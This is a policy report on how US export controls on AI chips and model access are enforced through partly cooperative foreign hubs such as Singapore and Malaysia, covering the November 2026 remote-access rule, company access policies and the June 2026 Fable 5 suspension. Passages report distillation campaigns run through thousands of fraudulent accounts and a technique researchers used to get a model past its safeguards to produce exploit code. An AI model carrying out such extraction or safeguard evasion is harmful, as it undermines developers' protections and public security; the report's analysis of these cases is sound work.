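# Enforcing restrictions on AI computing power and AI models through foreign hubs that cooperate only partly

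## Hubs, the two channels and partial cooperation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Leading American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not offer their models there. Some Chinese companies have kept using both the chips and the models, and much of that use runs through third countries such as Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. A *hub* is a country or territory outside the restricting state through which restricted customers obtain computing power or access to models. Being a hub is not an offense, and most of the business in these places is ordinary. In July 2026 the United States cleared the UAE's government and certain companies there to receive advanced chips without a license.

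The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American chip rules. Its Entity List names foreign companies, universities and other parties to whom exports need a license. BIS usually starts from a presumption of denial on these license applications, according to its *News and Updates*. For advanced chips, BIS also restricts all companies, listed or not, that have their headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargo that includes China. The same applies to any company whose *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in one of those places. These are the typical *restricted companies*, the ones the rules are meant to keep from getting the chips. But since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to ship one strong Nvidia chip, the H200, to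 China case by case.

### Chips, rented chips and models

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Engineers train a model by adjusting those numbers over a very large amount of data, and use it by running new inputs through the finished numbers. Both tasks consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once where an ordinary processor does a few. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000.

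A customer can use such a chip without owning it or being in the same country. Lawyers use the term remote access for using chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The customer logs in over the internet, loads its own data and programs, and pays by the hour. In late November 2026 an hour on Nvidia's B300 cost $7.19, according to an index reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At that price, running a thousand chips day and night for a month cost about $5.2 million. The chips stay where they are, but a customer who has trained a model on them downloads the weights. Bought and rented chips together make up the *compute channel*.

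In the *model channel*, a company keeps its model's weights on servers it controls and gives customers access through an app or an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. The customer opens an account and receives a secret key to attach to each request. The model runs on the company's servers, which return only the answer. Because the customer never has a copy of the model, the company can end access by closing the account. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run it on sufficient hardware, so no supplier can cut off access. A *two-channel restriction* covers both chips and model accounts.

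### One company, two purchases

Northlake, a hypothetical company, has its headquarters in Shenzhen and a subsidiary in a hub. The subsidiary has a local address and bank account, and a dozen staff. It wants a large amount of computing power and an account with an American model company.

Which government can enforce a restriction depends on the basis on which each claims jurisdiction. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two bases that matter most for data centers: a state may regulate what happens on its territory, and it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. American export law also claims jurisdiction over the product itself. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) from the U.S. Departments of Commerce, Treasury and Justice summarizes this as "the law follows the goods." American rules continue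 to apply when a controlled item moves from one foreign country to another or changes hands within one, and they can cover items that foreign factories make with American technology.

Northlake's subsidiary first tries to buy chips. On paper, the attempt fails at once, because any buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent has needed a license since November 2023, wherever the buyer is located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still stood. The chip maker is an American company in the United States, so BIS can punish it directly. But the chip maker needs to know who owns the buyer, and the best evidence may be in company records in the hub.

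The subsidiary therefore rents computing power in a data center that belongs to a local firm. The hub's government can use its ordinary powers to inspect the building, seize equipment or withdraw a permit. The United States claims authority over the chips inside, but for years that claim did not clearly cover renting them out. BIS had advised that computing capacity provided as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Since a rule of November 2026, renting out more than a set amount of computing power requires a license. If the operator were American, the United States could also give it orders on the basis of its nationality, and American operators are common. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States and found American operators behind 18% of them, but behind 48% of their investment value. The estimate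 is rough because the data end in 2024 and the researchers could identify no operator for more than half of the projects.

Last, the subsidiary opens its model account, giving a genuine local company name, address and means of payment. No goods cross a border, and no data center in the hub is involved. The model company is bound by U.S. law and its own terms of service, and the hub's government has little power over it unless it has an office there. The hub's government has full power over the subsidiary, but the subsidiary may not have broken any local law.

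| Party | What the United States can reach | What the hub's government can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American chip maker | The company itself: fines, license conditions, prosecution | Little, beyond any local office or warehouse |
| Data center under local ownership | The chips inside it, and its supply of new ones | The building, the permits, the staff and the customer records |
| Data center under an American operator | The chips, and the operator through its American parent | The same as for a local owner |
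| American model company | The company itself | Little, beyond any local office |
| Northlake's subsidiary | Its purchases of controlled goods | Its registration, accounts, premises and staff |
| Northlake in Shenzhen | Its access to American goods | Nothing directly |

Several governments can claim power over the same data center, but Richardson and colleagues argue that whether any of them gains control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Documents alone can also leave an investigator without an answer, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The Singapore cloud company, which is under American investigation, recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, and some of the transactions involved a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* recounts that Reuters reporters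 worked from 110 internal contract approvals, but the documents did not identify who finally used the computing power or establish any violation. Megaspeed maintains that it complies with the law.

### Why hubs exist

The controls themselves created much of the demand. BIS describes the October 2022 rules, which it reinforced a year later, as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that as those rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced American chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Companies in China could not lawfully buy the chips, but apparently could rent time on them in these countries. Import figures do not separate chips rented to Chinese companies from chips smuggled on to China or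 chips that serve Western cloud companies. *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (The Straits Times) reports that Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg that Western firms dominate the large cloud facilities in his country and mostly use the capacity themselves. He has an interest in saying so, but it is fair to caution against assuming that every chip in a hub serves Chinese users.

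Chinese demand for computing could have gone to many places, but physical conditions narrow the choice. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that computing cannot move freely because it needs electricity, cooling and reliable networks with short delays. Delay matters less for training a model, which takes weeks, than for running a chatbot whose users are waiting. Southeast Asia suits both because it has short cable routes to China and, in Malaysia and Thailand, room to build.

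Law and politics also matter. Governments in the region have tried to stay neutral between the United States and China and to take data center investment from both, Maria Monica Wihardja of Singapore's ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. A neutral government has no reason of its own to forbid a Chinese customer from renting a computer. Singapore in particular offers the stable government and predictable courts that companies of every nationality look for in a regional headquarters.

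Easy company registration is part of the same attraction, but it also makes a company's ultimate parent hard to find. Gerald Mako writes in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* that many Chinese technology firms own their foreign subsidiaries through several layers of holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong, and that the layers change with every merger or reorganization. Local regulators and data center operators often have no current record of the ultimate parent. Such structures also have ordinary commercial uses, so their presence is weak evidence of evasion.

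### Five enforcement tasks

If the United States wants to keep Northlake out, there are five things the hub's government could do to help.

A hub could control re-export at the border. American law forbids an unlicensed shipment from the hub to China, but the customs officers at the port work for the hub and need a domestic law to act on. Malaysia has required a permit for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025. Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law, and goods that enter the country may leave again without clear legal consequences.

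The hub's government could share customer information. Suppliers carry out *know-your-customer checks* to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. These checks began in finance to counter money laundering and the funding of terrorism, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes proposals to extend them to large cloud providers. A supplier sees only public information and what the customer tells it, while the hub's government also has company filings, customs entries and sometimes tax records. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) judge that tracking chips once they belong to a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires direct access to company records.

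A hub could admit foreign inspectors. An *end-use check* is an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and are being used as stated. BIS officials make some of these checks before they grant a license and others after delivery. They have no police powers abroad, and the International Trade Administration's *Country Commercial Guide* covers cases in which someone prevents them from completing a check. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but too costly for routine use. It also establishes only where a chip is. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question."

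A hub could prosecute false declarations. Someone who falsely tells a server dealer that the machines will stay in the hub has usually told that lie in the hub, where the witnesses and papers are. The United States can fine foreign companies on its own authority. Alfa Laval Middle East, a UAE firm, paid $415,695 in 2021 to settle a case in which export papers named a Dubai company as the end user of American equipment bound for Iran. But Alfa Laval belonged to an international group with American business to protect. For the people behind a shell company with nothing to lose in America, arrest is the more serious threat, and it requires extradition or a local prosecutor.

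Finally, it could police remote use by telling data centers whom they may serve and checking their records for compliance. This is the most demanding form of cooperation for a hub. The chips have not moved and nobody may have lied, so the government would be acting against a local business's paying customer to enforce another country's policy. Governments are more willing to act against named offenders. Malaysia, for example, has pledged to tell its data center operators not to serve companies on the American blacklist. Banning service to every company with a Chinese parent would be a much larger step.

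*Partial cooperation* means that a hub's government performs some of these tasks and declines or fails at others. Declining and failing look alike from Washington, but they call for different remedies. Mako thinks many Southeast Asian governments are constrained more by institutional capacity than by political will. If he is right, threats will achieve less than training and money would. A government may also prefer to let others do the enforcement. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has spoken of sharing information and finding a mechanism by which "America can do its own enforcement", as CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* reported.

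The number of tasks a hub performs is a poor measure of how well it blocks Northlake. Suppose the hub guards its port, admits inspectors and prosecutes liars, but does nothing else. The inspectors find every chip in its rack, and Northlake goes on renting them. If the hub also shares customer information, BIS can learn who the renter is and threaten the data center's supply of new chips, even though the hub itself never polices remote use. The port and the inspectors are irrelevant to the model account. A company register that shows who owns the subsidiary would help there, along with a prosecutor willing to act if the subsidiary lied about its ownership. A hub can therefore cooperate well on chips and contribute almost nothing on models.

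Enforcement can fall short through leakage or displacement. *Leakage* is access that restricted companies keep to the controlled chips or models, through gaps in the rules or breaches of them. For example, Northlake's subsidiary goes on renting H100s because nobody asks who owns it. *Displacement* is the move of blocked demand to other suppliers, places or technologies. For example, the model company closes Northlake's account, and Northlake downloads an open-weight Chinese model the same afternoon. Cloud providers can easily suspend a customer, but the customer can then go to a provider in a less regulated country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation. If that provider rents out the same controlled chips, the move counts as displacement for the first hub and leakage for Washington.

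## The US rule on remote access to chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that lost access to rented chips in one hub could rent the same kind in another. BIS tried to end this with an interim final rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect when it was published on November 19, 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, which in this case can be submitted for 60 days. The rule applies to data centers everywhere outside the United States.

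The rule contains two license requirements. The *data center control* applies to data centers anywhere abroad, depending on whom they serve. The *country control* applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS also tightened its rules for foreign factories that make chips to other companies' designs, which had been another way for Chinese companies to get advanced chips.

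BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, so BIS was apparently not the main agency behind it. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### What the older rules left open

BIS first advised in a formal opinion of January 2009 that renting out computing power falls outside its regulations. It confirmed this advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

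In October 2023 BIS published the rule that stops Northlake's subsidiary from buying chips in the hub. It requires a license for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The rule did not expressly cover a data center that keeps the chips and rents them to such a company, as The National Law Review notes, and Chinese companies continued to rent chips this way.

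The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, when BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the exceptions. Eighteen allied countries could receive chips without a license. Buyers in many other countries could expect approval until their country reached a cap, and a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without applying for a license.

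The AI Diffusion Rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This would have indirectly restricted renting chips. A Chinese company could have trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, but if the model was advanced enough, it would have needed a license to bring the weights home.

Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it, including the control on weights. In between, BIS relied on warnings. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS said in May 2025 that it is a red flag when a supplier's chips go to rental data centers to train models for Chinese companies, a sign that the chips might serve work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.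 A red flag obliges the supplier to examine the deal more closely but does not by itself forbid it.

### How the data center control works

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a license to ship advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to certain data centers abroad. The requirement applies if the company knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A company counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS also presumes knowledge if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers.

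The obligation continues after delivery. If a data center buys chips for local customers and a year later begins renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, the operator itself needs a license. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though they haven't moved. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them.

The limit applies to the total that all restricted companies receive together. Ten Chinese startups that each rent 100 H100s in the same data center exceed it, although none does so alone. BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting one customer across several linked sites.

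But a customer could do the splitting itself. Northlake might rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies. Each data center would be below the limit, and sharing a customer would not make them linked under BIS's definition, which concerns how the sites work together. Splitting makes it much harder to train a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. It matters much less for answering users' questions, since any site can handle any question. BIS has one tool against such arrangements, which is to notify a company individually that a particular shipment needs a license.

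The limit also doesn't restrict how long chips are used, because TPP measures how fast they work. A company that keeps 750 H100s busy for a year uses about 6.6 million chip-hours and stays below the limit, while one that rents 10,000 H100s for a weekend uses only 480,000 chip-hours but exceeds the limit more than thirteenfold. This fits BIS's aim of keeping restricted companies away from large volumes of chips, but a developer willing to wait can still do a lot of computing without exceeding the limit.

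**Indirect access.** The license requirement can apply even if a Singaporean AI company without Chinese owners rents the chips and Northlake never logs in. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation, which covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for "super intelligence", the rule's term for AI. So the data center may need a license even if the Singaporean company only sells Northlake access to a chatbot.

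How to count such access is less clear. If the Singaporean company rents 5,000 chips and Northlake is one of its thousand customers, Northlake's requests use only a small share of them. Counting only that share would leave most sellers of models well below the limit. If all 5,000 chips count, one Chinese subscriber is enough to require a license. A data center would then have to find out whom its customers sell to, which is much harder than finding out who its customers are.

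**Recommender systems.** No license is necessary if the data center provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, as online shops and social media apps do. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) stresses that the definition is narrow. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. A Chinese-owned video app could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to choose which clip to show next, but would lose the exception if the same system began writing captions. Compliance is hard to check because the same chips can also train a chatbot, and the report to BIS would not reveal it.

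**Existing services.** A data center that was already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by about February 17, 2027, to continue. BIS did not define "significant". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that the same 12 million TPP is a reasonable assumption. A data center that continues without a license faces restrictions on future exports to it.

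BIS reviews applications under the data center control case by case. For sales to a company with a Chinese parent, it also reviews some less powerful chips, such as the H200, case by case, but it presumes denial for more powerful ones. On paper, Northlake therefore has a better chance of lawfully renting a thousand B200s than of buying them.

### The 50 percent test

In its introduction to the rule, BIS also says that under the October 2023 requirement, chips were always "for" a restricted company if that company was the data center's main remote user, with more than half of its total computing power. On that reading, unlicensed shipments to such data centers have been violations for three years, and BIS advises the companies responsible to report themselves.

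The two tests cover different data centers. One with 200 H100s that rents 120 of them to Northlake is far below 12 million TPP, but the older requirement applies because Northlake is its main user. One with 10,000 H100s that rents 2,000 to Northlake is well below the 50 percent threshold but exceeds the new limit. If it rents Northlake only 700, neither requirement applies.

Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia had already imposed a similar requirement earlier in November, telling data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that followed this instruction would probably satisfy the older test but could still be far above the new limit, since 49 percent of a large data center is a great many chips.

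### The limit in chips

BIS does not say how much hardware the 12 million TPP amounts to. The National Law Review gives the following estimates, based on the manufacturers' performance figures.

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

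Nvidia also sells the B200 in racks of 72 chips that work as one machine. Four of these racks stay below the limit and five exceed it. The limit is also modest in dollar terms. At the late November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, renting 222 B300s around the clock costs about $1.15 million a month. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, at 26.9 million TPP, would have allowed about 1,700 H100s, although it applied to a year's shipments to one buyer and not to access by restricted companies.

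Two earlier rentals were far larger than the new limit. INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, used about 2,300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in a data center in Indonesia. At 36,000 TPP each, they total about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit. Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging app WeChat, got access to about 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. That is 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit. Both rentals would still be far above the limit if the estimate for the B200 were off by 10 or 20 percent.

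Neither INF Tech's rental nor Tencent's needed an American license under the usual reading of the rules at the time. Each now needs one by February if it is still running. If either company used more than half of the computing power of the data center it rented from, BIS's position is that the chips should not have arrived there without a license.

### Licenses by country

The country control applies regardless of how the chips will be used. Since November 19, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion (chips ending up with unauthorized users) higher than normal there. The secretary of commerce can add other countries.

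A large exception removes the license requirement if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. The reports list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type, number and TPP of the chips.

This exception does not apply to the data center control. Suppose an American cloud company ships 5,000 B200s to its own data center in Malaysia. It needs no license but must file the monthly reports. If it then rents 1,000 of the chips to Northlake's subsidiary, Northlake has access to 36 million TPP, and the cloud company needs a license, as a local operator would. BIS would not necessarily learn of the rental from the monthly reports, because they cover shipments and the rental may begin long after the last one.

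| Data center | License to receive chips at all? | License if restricted companies rent more than 12 million TPP? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American operator in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Japan | No | Yes |
| G42, an Emirati AI company, in the UAE | No, under an approval that runs to April 6, 2027 | Yes |
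| Any operator in the United States | No | No |

The rule does not apply to the chips in the last row because, as The National Law Review explains, chips in an American data center have not been exported. Northlake could therefore in principle rent a thousand H100s in Virginia. The United States has far more direct power over an operator in Virginia than over one in Malaysia, but the November rule does not add to that power.

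In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from two country groups that it treats with suspicion to one for close partners. That move alone would have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of approved recipients. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, these include UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval again. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license, but BIS presumes that it will grant one.

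The five countries get no such presumption. BIS decides case by case, and its criteria include how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government coordinates enforcement with BIS. A Malaysian data center's application can therefore fail because of what the Malaysian government does. BIS has also said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. According to Greenberg Traurig, the possible consequences include import restrictions, further license requirements and a downgrade in the country's export control status.

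This gives BIS an imprecise way to reward partial cooperation, because the review criteria mention export controls and enforcement only in general terms. A hub that controls shipments through its port and admits inspectors may be judged favorably even if it does nothing about chip rentals, although BIS could still treat that as tolerating evasion. The rule also puts more pressure on some companies than others. American cloud companies are exempt, and if Malaysia's finance officials are right that Western firms dominate the large facilities there, much of the country's capacity can grow without a license. Local operators are the ones hurt by a poor relationship between their government and BIS.

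### BIS's authority over rented chips

BIS's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts whether the act supports every part of the new rule, because BIS is now regulating a service that foreign companies provide, and BIS had advised for years that this service was outside its regulations.

Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to such access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports, but it has not become law. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it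 if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Because BIS had argued for the bill, WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed legislation. The inference is fair but not conclusive, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

The best argument for BIS is that the data center control regulates chips, not their rental. Nobody disputes that an Nvidia chip shipped from the United States to Indonesia is an export. BIS has long required licenses for otherwise unrestricted goods when the exporter knows they will serve a forbidden purpose, such as a missile program. On this view, giving a restricted company more than 12 million TPP is another forbidden purpose. The treatment of a change of use also has a precedent, because the regulations already defined a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use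 or end user. On this argument, the 2009 opinion can stand, and a data center may sell computing power to anyone, except with controlled chips that it obtained or kept for a purpose that needs a license.

The argument is stronger for new shipments than for past ones. If the 50 percent test had made it illegal since 2023 to ship chips to a data center that mainly served a Chinese company, it is odd that BIS in May 2025 described supplying chips for such work only as a red flag. Lawyers also treated the question as open after the 2023 rules. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* noted that BIS's later corrections did not discuss whether "further controls" might address rented computing. BIS could answer that its 2025 statement covered all training for Chinese companies, including rentals well below half of a data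 center. But a company facing a penalty for a 2024 shipment would have a good case that it had no fair warning.

Existing services pose a different problem, because if the chips arrived lawfully and the customers have not changed, no new export, transfer or change of use has occurred that would need a license. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a data center would break by continuing those services after February 17.

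A court may not decide these questions soon. The 2018 act shields BIS from most of the usual lawsuits against agency rules, so the first real test may come when a company contests a penalty. Many operators will probably comply before then because they need American chips to expand. BIS has threatened to refuse licenses for those chips as its sanction for existing services, which it can do under its ordinary power over exports.

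## Restrictions on access to AI models

The November rule regulates chips, so it does not stop an American company that runs its model on servers in Virginia from opening an account for Northlake's subsidiary in Singapore. Whether the subsidiary gets an account depends mainly on the company's terms of service, a private contract that the company writes and enforces. The US government has also occasionally stepped in. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to take two of the strongest models in the world offline for nearly three weeks.

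### Location and ownership

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, restricts access by location. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists the only places where customers may use its API, and China is not among them. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend anyone "accessing or offering access" from elsewhere, so the rule covers resellers as well as users. Northlake's subsidiary in Singapore can have an account, although Northlake itself, in Shenzhen, cannot.

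Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a list of supported places, and its *Commercial Terms* bind customers and their users to that list. In September 2025 it added an ownership test, announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic now refuses to serve companies whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported place, wherever they operate. That includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported places.

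The 50 percent figure is only one example of control. If Northlake held 45 percent of a Singaporean firm and chose most of its directors, Anthropic could still refuse the firm access. A company whose Chinese founders moved to Singapore and hold the shares personally is a harder case, because the figure covers only shares that companies own.

The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times in July 2026 that they supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that the United States accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the export controls in force did not generally prohibit such companies from using American models through foreign subsidiaries, but Anthropic's terms exclude all three subsidiaries.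 Alibaba has asked an American court to take it off the list, calling the listing "arbitrary and capricious".

OpenAI told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. Google said its AI tools are available in markets that include Singapore and Hong Kong, under usage policies that forbid customers from training rival models on their output. According to the Free Press Journal, Google also acknowledged that geographic restrictions are not enough to stop sophisticated users.

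Anthropic's main reason for blocking sales to Chinese firms is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. In its view, a foreign subsidiary cannot easily resist that pressure, even if its staff would prefer to. Anthropic also gave a competitive reason, that these firms could use Claude to advance their own AI development. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that a company executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

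Location is a less useful basis for restricting AI models than for restricting chips. A chip's location determines which government can seize it, but a model's output is usually text, which an engineer in Singapore can email to Shenzhen in seconds. If the aim is to keep that output from a Chinese parent company, the customer's ownership is a better test than its location. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argues that Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever those firms log in.

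OpenAI's position also has an advantage, because a subsidiary with an account in its own name leaves a record under that name, while a company that is barred outright has a reason to use someone else's. This helps only if OpenAI notices misuse early enough for the record to be useful, and there is little public evidence on how often it does.

### Distillation

The misuse that worries the companies most is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends many prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, stores the answers, and trains its own model, the student, on these pairs of prompts and answers. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the teacher's answers, by minimizing the sum of −log *p*(answer | prompt) over all the stored pairs, where *p* is the student's probability. With enough varied examples,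 the student also starts to answer new prompts much as the teacher would.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The training procedure is the same whether a company distills its own model or another company's, so the dispute is about permission.

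Distillation made model accounts a security issue because it can partly make up for a lack of chips. The teacher model's developer has already spent the computing power needed to produce good answers, and the student model's developer gets those answers for the price of an API account. Training on them transfers some of the teacher's ability to the student, even though the teacher's weights never leave its developer's servers. It is harder to establish how much blocking distillation slows a rival.

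Distillation is also hard to detect because a single prompt from a campaign can look exactly like a programmer's question. The pattern across many prompts, often from many accounts, reveals the campaign.

### The Alibaba accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. The prompts in these exchanges concentrated on software engineering and on reasoning by agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of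 running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Divided evenly, this comes to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Someone who programs with Claude at work could easily send that many. A per-account limit low enough to catch such a campaign would therefore also annoy paying customers.

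The figures and the attribution to Alibaba come from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba and has lobbied for stronger export controls on AI. In the same month, OpenAI suspended API access for Alibaba-linked users because it suspected distillation, and reported the activity to the US government. OpenAI's suspicion gives Anthropic's account some support but does not confirm its figures.

If Anthropic is right, its ownership rule did not keep Alibaba out, even though the rule had been in force for more than seven months when the campaign began. OpenAI's more permissive policy did not prevent suspected distillation either. Determined companies can get around either kind of rule by using false identities or intermediaries with their own accounts. A ban on Chinese-owned customers still simplifies enforcement in one respect, because Anthropic can close an account solely on the ground that it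 is linked to Alibaba, while OpenAI has to decide whether a customer it accepted is misusing the service.

### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that this included the company's own foreign employees.

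Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. It had nothing to do with Singapore or distillation. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it tested, including several of its own older ones, could produce the same demonstration. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with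 Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

A bipartisan group of House members asked the administration for its reasons, as Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

On June 26 the government exempted approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order. On June 30 it lifted the controls, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, with a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organizations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the conditions. Anthropic had agreed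 to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

The order used a third test, nationality. In the export regulations, the definition that applied covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organizations not incorporated there. This gives odd results for company customers:

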